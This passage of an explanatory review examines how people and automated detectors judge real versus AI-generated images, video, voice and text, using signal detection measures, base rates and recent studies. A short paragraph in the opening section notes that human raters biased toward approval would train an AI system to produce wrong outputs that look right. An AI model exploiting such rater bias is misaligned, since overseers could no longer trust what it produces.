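# How crowds and experts err when judging real and synthetic media, and what this shows about human oversight of AI

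## How right and wrong judgments about media are counted

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that an AI system generated or substantially altered. In a typical study of how people detect them, a few dozen to a few thousand participants look at photographs or listen to voices and judge whether each one is real or synthetic, and the researchers count the mistakes. Mistakes can be counted the same way when people check an AI system's work, because they also have to look at each item and accept or reject it.

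Mistakes in either direction can cause harm. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, a social media account posted an AI-generated image showing the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, halted trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, and 32 services ran late, according to Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. Dismissing a genuine photograph of a broken bridge as AI-generated could have caused far more harm.

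That image was synthetic, but it was not a deepfake in the narrow sense, which covers synthetic media that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The EU AI Act's wider definition also covers objects, places and events, and under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 the thing shown need only be something that could plausibly exist, as Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Drowning in AI Slop*. A count of "deepfakes" can therefore include quite different things from one study to the next.

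To score judgments, researchers need the ground truth, which is what each item really is, established independently of the judges being tested. This is fairly easy in a laboratory, where researchers can generate the synthetic items themselves and take the real ones from a known archive, but it is hard on a live platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who were all used to working with AI content, annotated 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Pairs of coders labelled 450 of the posts and agreed 79 to 98% of the time, depending on the label. After correction for chance agreement, the scores were only 0.59 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the coders settled their differences by discussion. A study that scores a crowd against expert labels is therefore partly comparing one set of judges with another.

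### Four outcomes and one average

A judge who calls a synthetic item synthetic scores a hit, and one who calls it real makes a miss. Calling a real item synthetic is a false alarm, and calling it real is correct. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items the judge calls synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items the judge calls synthetic.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the results for real and synthetic items. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) had 1,276 people classify images, video and audio, and report a mean accuracy of 51.2%. Participants correctly classified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of the synthetic ones, whereas random guessing would have got about half of each right. They leaned quite heavily towards answering "real", which the mean accuracy doesn't show.

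A judge flags an item by calling it synthetic. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are synthetic. Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of synthetic items that the judge flags. Precision depends on both the judge and the base rate, which is the share of items in a given stream that are synthetic.

### Sensitivity and bias

Judges can raise their hit rate, the share of synthetic items they correctly identify, just by answering "synthetic" more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates this tendency from the ability to tell synthetic media from real media. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account.

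Suppose each item gives the judge an impression of how fake it is, which can be treated as a number that only the judge can observe. Synthetic items produce higher numbers on average than real ones, but both kinds vary, so their bell curves overlap. The judge says "synthetic" whenever the number exceeds a chosen cut-off, called the criterion. The hit rate H is the share of the area under the synthetic curve that is above the criterion, and the false alarm rate F is the same share for the real curve. Lowering the criterion raises both H and F. H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

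The calculation uses the inverse normal function, z, which converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

which is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A value of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart, and a clearly negative value means that the judge tends to get them the wrong way round. Response bias is

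c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

which is the distance from the criterion to the point where the curves cross. At c = 0 the judge favours neither answer. A negative c means a readiness to say "synthetic", a positive c a leaning towards "real". Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.

Two judges can be equally good at telling real from synthetic media but have opposite biases. Suppose Judge A has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25, A's d' is 1.09 and c is −0.29. Judge B has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so the two z values are 0.25 and −0.84. B's d' is also 1.09, but c is +0.29.

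On an even mix of real and synthetic items, A and B also have the same accuracy. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of teaching notes, gives accuracy in that case as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, and H − F is 0.4 for both, so both score 70%. The tie is a little misleading, though, because a judge who discriminates better could get the same score. A third judge with 95% hits and 55% false alarms would have a d' of 1.52, higher than A's or B's, but would still score 70% because they would call more than half of the real items synthetic.

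The distinction has practical uses. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America complained that radiologists classified the same X-ray differently. This puzzled the profession until researchers traced part of the disagreement to differing response biases. Radiologists then learned to go through all the images with a lenient criterion and re-examine the positives with a strict one. Stanislaw and Todorov add that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion drifts, so a remedy that assumed failing eyesight or attention would not work.

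d' has its own weak spot. It is independent of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and nobody can check this from yes-or-no answers alone; participants have to give graded ratings. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption. A small difference in d' between two groups with very different values of c therefore deserves some suspicion.

### What the base rate does to a flag

Suppose judges A and B move from the even mix to a stream of 1,000 items of which 50 are synthetic, a base rate of 5%. A catches 40 of the 50 but also flags 380 real items. B catches 30 and flags 190 real items. A's accuracy drops to 61% and B's rises to 79%, although neither judge has changed. Only about 10% of A's flags and 14% of B's are correct.

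| Base rate | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| 25% | 65% | 75% | 40% | 50% |
| 5% | 61% | 79% | 10% | 14% |

If p is the base rate, precision = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) derive this formula from Bayes' rule in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* and point out that precision falls to p for a viewer who is only guessing. Such a viewer's verdict of "fake" adds no information to the base rate. When synthetic items are rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate. For half of A's flags to be right at a 5% base rate, A would have to cut false alarms from 40% to about 4% while keeping the same hit rate.

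B is not necessarily the better judge. B misses 20 of the 50 synthetic items and A only 10, so a newsroom that sends every flagged picture to a second check might well prefer A. Accuracy is also a poor goal when most items are real. If 95% are real, someone who called everything real would be 95% accurate but would catch no synthetic items. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, a perception experiment, gives the accuracy-maximising criterion as ln(a)/d', where a is here the odds of a real item against a synthetic one. With odds of 19 to 1 and a d' of 1.09, c is about 2.7, and a judge who adopted it would catch fewer than 2% of the synthetic items.

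Actual base rates of AI content vary widely by platform and date. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) collects several estimates: under 0.5% of image posts through late 2023, about 2.5% of Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024, over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles, and roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. A June 2025 audit cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found AI content in about a quarter of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. Several of these numbers come from automated detectors, which have their own hit and false alarm rates, so the estimates, especially the low ones, could be quite inaccurate.

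### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Some errors are random. A judge's attention slips, or the same judge calls a borderline photograph real one day and synthetic the next. Over many judgments, these errors largely cancel out. Systematic errors go in the same direction across judges or items, as when a whole group is biased towards answering "real". Collecting more judgments from that group measures the bias more precisely but doesn't remove it.

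Correlated errors are mistakes that different judges tend to make on the same items. They can occur without any overall bias toward answering "real" or "fake". A crowd could miss ten particular fakes, raise false alarms over ten particular photographs, and still have a c of zero. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, report that in one of their experiments the real video with the lowest accuracy was a hot-mic recording of Barack Obama with Dmitry Medvedev. A larger audience would probably have shared the participants' doubts about that clip, so the gain from pooling judgments depends on how much the judges' errors overlap.

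All of this also applies to the supervision of AI. An oversight signal is a human judgment of an AI output that developers use to train, evaluate or monitor the system. It can fail by false approval (accepting a wrong output) or by false rejection (refusing a correct one). The direction of the error matters because a system trained on people's ratings learns to produce what they approve, so a consistent bias towards false approval rewards outputs that are wrong but look right.

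### How tests differ

Published scores come from different kinds of tests. In one common design, participants see a single item and judge whether it is real or synthetic. In another, they see a real item and a synthetic item side by side and pick the synthetic one. Because they must pick exactly one item from each pair, a general tendency to say "synthetic" cannot affect the score.

The side-by-side test also yields higher scores for the same ability. Stanislaw and Todorov give the expected share of correct choices as Φ(d'/√2), where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations back into a proportion. Judges A and B, who both score 70% on single items, would both score about 78% on pairs.

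Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed faces from the same pool either one at a time or in pairs. Without training, super-recognizers (people with exceptional face recognition) identified 41% of the AI faces shown one at a time, and a separate group of them chose correctly in 54% of pairs. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 41% is a hit rate from people who leaned towards answering "real" (c was 0.32), while the 54% is an accuracy for which guessing gives 50%. In d', the two groups scored 0.02 and 0.18, and neither score differed reliably from zero.

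Many tests use half real and half synthetic items, though *Warning* (2023), a listening test of speech deepfakes, acknowledges that this does not match the proportion outside tests. Groh and colleagues varied the proportion by showing 1,006 people 20 political speeches each, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated, without telling them how many. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the two groups. But the people who saw mostly fabrications were 7.2 points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones, so they leaned further towards "real" when fakes were common. If they had adapted to the mix, they would have leaned the other way. Perhaps people assume about half of each and spread their answers to match, though the experiment did not test this. If so, a test with very few fakes would produce more false alarms.

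Whether participants know that they are looking for fakes may matter most. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) notes that people online usually take in a picture within a fraction of a second and without suspicion. Cooke and colleagues partly recreated these conditions. Their participants scrolled through a feed at their normal pace, got no feedback and did not know the proportion of synthetic items, but they knew the task.

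Lewis and colleagues compared viewers with and without a warning. Without one, 32.9% of those who saw a deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise among four genuine clips noticed something out of the ordinary, as did 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips. Among viewers who knew that at least one of the five clips was fake, 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else. This figure is hard to interpret because viewers had to judge all five clips correctly to be counted. If errors on the five clips were independent, judge B would do this about 25% of the time and judge A about 10%, while a viewer who picked one clip at random would do it 20% of the time.

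In another experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each clip. These viewers voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. When the researchers had asked a different group directly about authenticity, participants caught 72% of deepfakes made by the same method and wrongly doubted 14% of the real videos. The formulas give only rough values for pooled figures, but they put d' at about 1.1 for the unprompted viewers and 1.7 for the prompted ones, and c at about 1.0 and 0.25. The unprompted viewers could still tell the videos apart about as well as judges A and B, but they needed much stronger evidence before they voiced suspicion, and some may have had doubts that they did not write down. Showing an obvious deepfake at the start raised correct suspicions by 7.4 points (a borderline result) and false ones by 6.3, roughly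 what one would expect if the reminder mainly lowered the criterion.

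## How often people mistake synthetic media for real, and real for synthetic

The broadest estimate comes from *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues that combines the results of many earlier studies. In June and October 2024, they searched for papers that measured how well people detect high-quality deepfakes. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated content made to pass as real, including text. They found 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Some papers report several experiments, so the meta-analysis covers 67 separate accuracy results.

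| Medium | Results | Pooled accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2 to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8 to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1 to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4 to 65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9 to 62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, the score expected from guessing on an even mix of real and fake items. Diel and colleagues conclude that people detect deepfakes at chance level in all four media.

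### What "at chance" means

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the results are consistent with a true average of 60% as well as 50%. For audio, the interval runs from far below chance to above 80%, so those eight results show almost nothing about how well people detect fake audio. The intervals also overlap too much to rank the four media.

The width comes mostly from differences between the studies. If all 86,155 people had taken one test, the margin of error would be a fraction of a percentage point, but they took dozens of different tests, with fakes that ranged from crude to very good. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 and also found that accuracy varied widely and that the studies measured it in ways that were hard to compare.

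A second meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), combined 51 experiments on still images of faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, close to the 55.5% that Diel and colleagues found. Unlike Diel and colleagues, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues found their average to be above chance, but this difference matters little to someone who has to rely on such judgments.

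Average accuracy can be near 50% even when people aren't just guessing. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, a web experiment by Pavão, average accuracy was 53.8%, but accuracy on single images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each image got about 39 judgments. If everyone had been guessing, nearly all the images would have scored between 30% and 70%. Some images therefore contained clues people could use, and a few probably misled them.

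Diel and colleagues also put the chance of detecting a deepfake at 39%, which they derive from an odds ratio of 0.64 (odds of 0.64 to 1) and call worse than chance. But a guesser who favours "real" will also miss most fakes, so this figure has to be compared with how often people call real items fake. If half of the items were fake and overall accuracy was 55.5%, people got about 72% of the real items right and called the other 28% fake. This is a rough inference, because the pooled figures of 39% and 55.5% come from different sets of results. On these numbers, people could tell fakes from real items slightly better than chance, but clearly leaned towards answering "real".

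### Images

The generators in those 56 papers date from 2024 or earlier. Newer papers on images report average accuracy from 54% to 85%, and the choice of images explains much of the difference between those averages.

Pavão's 54% is at the low end. To make the synthetic images, Pavão took the captions of real photographs of men and women, ran each one through Midjourney v7 several times, and kept the most realistic results. This gave the 165 participants a harder set than a random sample. Pavão accepts this bias, arguing that people who post AI images also pick their best attempts. The figure seems reasonable for images carefully chosen to deceive, but too low for AI images in general.

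*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 287,000 judgments from Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not", which used a mixture of flawed and convincing images. Some 12,500 players made these judgments in one week of August 2024, and they were right 62% of the time. They did worst, at under 50%, on faces from generative adversarial networks (an older kind of generator) and on real photographs in which AI had replaced one element. Most of the other images came from systems such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, which newer ones have since replaced. The researchers expect that people would score lower now.

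People scored higher in other large tests. In one with more than 50,000 participants and nearly 750,000 judgments, described in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes*, people recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. The highest average was in Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), where 1,664 people classified 20 portraits each between August 2025 and January 2026 and got 85.2% right.

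Several features of the portrait test may have made it easy. All the synthetic portraits came from two systems, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and all the real ones from a single photo collection, so any consistent difference in style would have helped participants tell them apart. Participants first did four practice trials with feedback. Two thirds of the portraits in the pool were synthetic, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Accuracy also varied widely between people. Among those who used a phone, it fell by 0.6 points per year of age, or about 18 points between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old.

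To see how much the generator matters, researchers need to hold the other conditions fixed. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, did so with the kind of photograph that people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had a language model describe 200 real photographs and gave the descriptions to six image generators. They used the first valid image each time, without picking the best. The 136 lay participants judged 64.8% of the items correctly, leaving out the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure". The share of synthetic images they caught depended heavily on the source:

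| Generator | Synthetic images caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% |

The overall 65% averages results for two generators whose output people mostly recognized as synthetic and four whose output was much harder to recognize. If the test had used only the two easiest generators, the same participants would have seemed quite skilled. A figure from 2024, or from a test that used one weak generator, can't be applied to the best current systems.

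Participants called 48.5% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures synthetic but only 35.8% of the real photographs, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Tan and colleagues overlook this when they describe the results for the two hardest generators as indistinguishable from a coin flip, the same mistake as "worse than chance" above. For Gemini-3-Pro-Image, d' is about 0.3, against roughly 0.8 for all six generators together. With about 200 judgments per generator, the gap between the two rates is probably more than noise, but it is far too small for anyone to settle a dispute by eye.

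People also catch fewer AI images after the images have been shared through apps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 192 people on original images, on images that had passed through messaging and social media apps two to six times, and on images that the researchers had printed or displayed and then photographed or scanned. One group saw everyday scenes and, before any practice, caught 64.9% of the original AI images but only 46.9% of the shared ones. The other group saw wars, disasters, politics and similar subjects, and its rate fell from 46.2% to 23.3%. Compression removes fine detail, so laboratory tests with clean files may overestimate how well people detect AI images in a social media feed.

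Studies have produced opposite results on which subjects people judge most accurately. Cooke and colleagues found that people were least accurate on human faces (46.6%) and most accurate on landscapes (54.7%). In the Microsoft quiz, players did best on people and worst on landscapes. The two studies used different generators and different photographs, and either difference could explain the reversal.

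### Video

Recent video generators can produce a whole scene from a written prompt, whereas earlier deepfakes mostly changed a face in existing footage. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney in November 2025. They showed 973 US adults 18 silent clips each of ordinary scenes, half of them synthetic, and participants judged 62.5% correctly on average. The researchers screened the synthetic clips for realism and chose the final set using a pilot test, so the score applies to fairly good output, though probably not to the most deceptive.

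Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%. The lowest-scoring quarter averaged 45% after predicting 59%, while the top quarter averaged 82% after predicting 64%. This is weak evidence that the worst judges are the most overconfident, because each person judged only 18 clips and many people in the bottom quarter were probably just unlucky. If everyone had the same true accuracy of 62.5%, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual figure was 14.

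As with images, how often people detect synthetic video varies widely with how it was made. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, 18 of them synthetic. Participants detected 79% of the clips animated from a still image, 49% of those that extended real footage beyond the frame, and 43% of those that Veo 3 generated from text. Five designers had produced several candidates for each condition and kept the best. There were only six clips per method, and the methods used different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model or from chance in the choice of clips.

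Synthetic videos of crises could do the most harm. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had nine generators continue from the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Twenty reviewers then judged the results without knowing the source. They recognised 60.3% of the generated videos as generated, but only 45.1% of those from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. They also mistook 22.8% of the real crisis videos for generated ones. The four open-source generators were easier to spot than the five closed ones (68.6% against 52.9% on average), and this was true for all 20 reviewers. Twenty people is a small sample, but they made tens of thousands of judgments, so the differences between generators are fairly secure.

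Sound helps a little. In a test by Cooke and colleagues, accuracy on the same 30 clips was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. This is a cleaner comparison than most between media, since the picture stayed the same. The scores from Xue and colleagues and Sarfraz and colleagues might therefore have been a few points higher with sound. But the effect depends on where the sound comes from. When Cooke and colleagues combined synthetic video with authentic audio, people got 43.4% right, compared with 49% when both were synthetic.

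### Voices and text

Recent evidence on voices and text is much more limited. In the study by Cooke and colleagues, circulated from 2024 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, people classified 53.7% of audio clips correctly. They did slightly better in languages they spoke (55.3%) than in foreign ones (52.3%).

Research on voice cloning, in which a system imitates a particular person, often measures whether listeners think a clone is that person's voice, rather than whether they can tell it is synthetic. Sarfraz and colleagues report that Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. *VIPBench* (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. Neither result gives a miss rate, because a listener could find that a clone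 sounds exactly like a colleague and still suspect a machine. Both results still matter for fraud, because someone who answers a call from a familiar voice is usually wondering who it is and may never ask whether it's synthetic.

The 52% figure for text from Diel and colleagues comes from 15 results from before late 2024, and language models have improved greatly since. Pavão cites a 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke, which used excerpts from German theses, as evidence that readers do only slightly better than guessing. There is little reason to think readers have since become better at telling AI text from human text by the words alone, but the size of any decline is unknown.

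### Which way people err

Until recently, studies seemed to agree that people mistake synthetic media for real more often than the reverse. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), participants correctly identified 66.9% of real photographs and 55.8% of AI images. In *MiRAGeNews* (2024), which tested news images with captions, people correctly identified 97% of the real items but only 45.8% of the generated ones. Stockner and colleagues confirmed the same pattern across studies of faces.

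Results from the newer studies are more mixed. The d' and c values below are rough estimates from the published percentages, except for those Xue and colleagues report themselves. A positive c again means a tendency to answer "real".

| Study | Real items right | Synthetic items right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues, all media | 64.6% | 38.8% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Li and colleagues, everyday images | 78.9% | 51.3% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
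| Li and colleagues, wars, disasters etc. | 76.2% | 32.9% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Liang and colleagues, crisis videos | 71.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, videos | 64% | 57% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | 55.8% | 51.8% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Xue and colleagues, videos | 63.5% | 61.5% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Roca and colleagues, images | about 60% | 63% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
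| Tan and colleagues, evidence photographs | 64.2% | 65.4% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Kellogg Insight, images | 74% | 76% | 1.4 | 0.0 |

In every study in the table where people clearly favoured one answer, that answer was "real". In about half of the studies, though, they mistook synthetic media for real and real media for synthetic almost equally often. The public may have grown more suspicious as AI content has spread, but the table can't establish this, because the studies also differ in their subjects, instructions and choice of real items, and the strongest leaning towards "real" comes from 2025.

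The figures for Li and colleagues are from before a short learning phase. Averaged over the tests before and after it, participants in both groups got about 80% of real images right, but only 58% of AI images of everyday life and 40% of those of wars, disasters and similar events. Asked at the end which answer they favoured when they couldn't decide, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the other group said "AI-generated". Their actual answers leaned clearly towards "real", so what people say about their own bias is poor evidence of it. People may favour "AI-generated" only for the few images they puzzle over and accept most of the others as real without much thought, although the study did not test this.

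Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues got more real clips right than synthetic ones, so the totals don't show the tendency the paper reports for viewers to assume that clips were synthetic. The claim does fit one category, nature, where viewers called about half of the real clips synthetic.

An average c of zero can also conceal biases in opposite directions. In the study by Tan and colleagues, participants rejected 35.8% of real images and missed 34.6% of synthetic ones overall. But they rejected 51.3% of real receipts and missed only 29.1% of synthetic ones, while for damaged electronics they rejected 31.2% of real photographs and missed 43.1% of fakes. A court that heard only the overall result might think that lay judgment favours neither side, although an honest customer's receipt would more likely than not be rejected. Some real images also misled most players in the Microsoft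 quiz. The only three images that fewer than 20% of players got right were all real, and the hardest was a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, which 12.6% recognised as authentic.

Most of these tests used about as many real items as synthetic ones. If only 5% of the items were synthetic and error rates stayed the same, participants in Tan and colleagues' study would be right only about 9% of the time when they flagged an item as synthetic, and the more accurate participants described by Kellogg Insight would be right 13% of the time. Liang and colleagues used about nine generated videos for every real one, so their reviewers were nearly always right when they called a video generated.

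### People and detectors on the same items

Automated detectors can be far better than people at spotting fake images of faces, but worse at spotting fake videos. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* reports a January 2026 study by the psychologist Natalie Ebner and colleagues. About 2,200 people and two algorithms rated 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. The people performed at chance, while the algorithms averaged 97% and 79% accuracy. When about 1,900 people watched 70 short videos of someone talking, they got 63% right, and the algorithms were close to chance.

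People sometimes detect synthetic images better than machines do. In Tan and colleagues' test on evidence photographs, people caught 65.4% of the synthetic images, while three specialised detectors caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2%. The researchers also tested four general-purpose AI models that accept images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None misclassified any real photographs as synthetic, but on average they caught only 44% of the synthetic images, and 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

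Much of the models' weakness came from their threshold for calling an image synthetic. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its stated confidence to score how synthetic an image looked, then measured how often a synthetic image scored higher than a real one. Gemini 3 Flash ranked such pairs correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Two of the other three models also did better than people, but all three of these models called an image synthetic only when the evidence was very strong.

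In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the best of 17 detectors reached 89.6% accuracy. Before practice, people averaged 65.1% on everyday scenes and 54.5% on the other subjects. The comparison favours the detectors somewhat, because the researchers had tuned most of them on part of the same dataset, and people saw only a sample of it. Detectors can also depend on features that ordinary sharing destroys. One detector, SAFE, caught 98.3% of the original AI images but only 0.9% of them after they had passed through the apps. People lost accuracy too, but far less. Roca and colleagues report that Microsoft's own detector is right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI images, but accuracy on clean files is weak evidence of accuracy on shared ones.

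A second opinion is most useful when its errors fall on different items from those of the first. The four AI models tended to get the same evidence photographs wrong, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between their patterns of correct and incorrect answers. The correlations between people and each model were only 0.26 to 0.34. Even so, both the people and the models were wrong on 15.2% of the images.

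The detectors offered little help with the most deceptive videos. Liang and colleagues collected 633 generated crisis clips, each of which had fooled all five reviewers assigned to it. On these clips and their real counterparts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy averaged 54.7% across the two classes, compared with 61.2% on a similar set not filtered this way. Seven conventional detectors were near chance on both sets. Two detectors built on multimodal models did better, at 72.0% and 74.5%, but both fell to 53.7% when the researchers replaced the timestamps in their prompts with frame numbers, so they had relied largely on something other than the picture.

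## What viewers look at and why it misleads them

Someone judging a profile photo by its appearance alone may notice that the skin is very smooth. They then need to know whether smooth skin is more common in AI portraits than in photographs, and to decide how smooth is too smooth, since many real people have good skin or good lighting. They can go wrong at any step, by overlooking the skin, taking smoothness as a sign of a real person, or setting the limit so low that they reject many real photographs.

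Psychologists often use Egon Brunswik's lens model to describe how people judge whether media is real. In this model, a cue's validity is how well it separates AI items from real ones, and its utilization is how strongly it sways the viewer. People can rely heavily on a cue that has no validity. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people classified faces and voices and then reported which cues they had used. Those who relied more on inflection (emphasis and emotion in the speech) were more likely to call a voice human, but no more likely to be right. Those who listened for breathing were slightly more accurate.

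People judging faces mostly mention the skin. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) asked 54 people how they had told AI faces from real ones in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*. Two thirds named texture or blemishes, 44% a gut feeling, 37% single features such as eyebrows, and 35% symmetry or spacing. In the portrait test by Kim and Kim, phone users who named texture scored 4 percentage points higher than otherwise similar participants. Those who named a painting-like look scored 2.4 points higher, and those who named intuition 1.9. The other common cues made no reliable difference. These effects are small, and people may also be poor at reporting what influenced them.

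Viewers in Kim and Kim's test correctly identified AI images faster than real ones. Perhaps they could stop searching once they found a telltale flaw, whereas nothing in a photograph can prove that it is real. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) gives image-by-image results for the experiment that Kellogg Insight described, and they fit this explanation. Accuracy reached 99% on the most obvious AI image, but only 92% on the easiest real photograph and 28% on the hardest real photograph.

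When viewers find no flaw, most seem to answer "real". The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people assume things are genuine until something makes them suspicious. Ivory and colleagues' participants leaned towards "real" for both faces (c of 0.24) and voices (0.07), even though they knew some were synthetic. The paper prints these values with the opposite sign.

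### Faces that look more real than real ones

People who misread cues can do worse than guess. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) used the term hyperrealism for cases where people judge AI faces to be human more often than real ones. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid, in which participants judged 69.5% of White AI faces to be human, but only 52.2% of real White faces. For faces of other races, the two rates were about equal.

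Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 White Americans and got much the same result. Participants judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces to be human, against 51.1% of the real ones. Their d' was −0.49, which means they tended to mistake each kind of face for the other rather than guess. Four of the five faces most often judged human were synthetic, and four of the five most often judged synthetic were real.

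The proposed cause comes from face-space theory, which treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. Typical faces cluster around the average face at the centre, while distinctive ones lie further out, where they have fewer close neighbours and are easier to tell apart and remember. A generator learns the most common patterns in its training pictures, so its faces may fall near the centre and look familiar even to people who have never seen them. StyleGAN2, which generated these faces, was trained on pictures of faces that were about 69% White, which could explain why its White faces were the convincing ones.

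To test this, Miller and colleagues had 610 new participants, who did not know that any faces were synthetic, each rate faces on one of 14 attributes. As predicted, raters found the AI faces more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable. They also found them better proportioned. The lens model showed that people in the earlier experiment had wrongly taken good proportions, familiarity and low memorability as signs of a human. Together, these three attributes had an effect of −0.67 (in standardised units) on correct judgment. People read attractiveness, symmetry and lighting correctly, but their combined effect was only +0.37.

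A machine-learning model that used only the 14 average ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly. Ordinary people could therefore see the information they needed, but they weighed it badly.

### How well face space explains it

AI faces do seem to be more average than real ones. James Dunn and colleagues (*Too good to be true*, 2026) used neural networks built for face recognition and again found that AI faces were closer to the average. Ivory and Nightingale (*Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, 2026) located 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces and measured how far each face was from the average real face of the same gender and race. Synthetic faces were closer by roughly half a standard deviation, whether they came from StyleGAN2 or from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model (a newer type of generator that turns random noise into a picture).

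Whether averageness fools people is less clear. Ivory and Nightingale split the faces into 24 groups by source, gender and race, and averageness did not reliably predict how often people judged a face correctly in any group. Dunn and colleagues found that super-recognizers tended to call the more central faces AI, but ordinary participants did not. According to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, the ordinary participants relied heavily on how young a face looked.

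Miller and colleagues' own results fit this. Their participants did not use averageness either. Most of the misleading effect (−0.47 of the −0.67) came from good proportions, an attribute the researchers took from participants' comments rather than from the theory. Landmarks also capture only a face's geometry, not its skin or lighting. Face space may well describe the faces that generators produce without fully explaining why viewers take them for real.

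Sulimani and colleagues' memory test gives some support to the part about familiarity. People looked at 32 faces and then picked the one they had seen from each of 32 pairs. They were right 72.9% of the time when that face was synthetic and 66.6% when it was real, which the researchers report as better recognition of AI faces. But the advantage came entirely from mixed pairs:

| Pair shown | Seen face was AI | Seen face was real |
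|---|---|---|
| Both faces of the same kind | 65.5% | 74.8% |
| One AI face, one real face | 79.8% | 58.2% |

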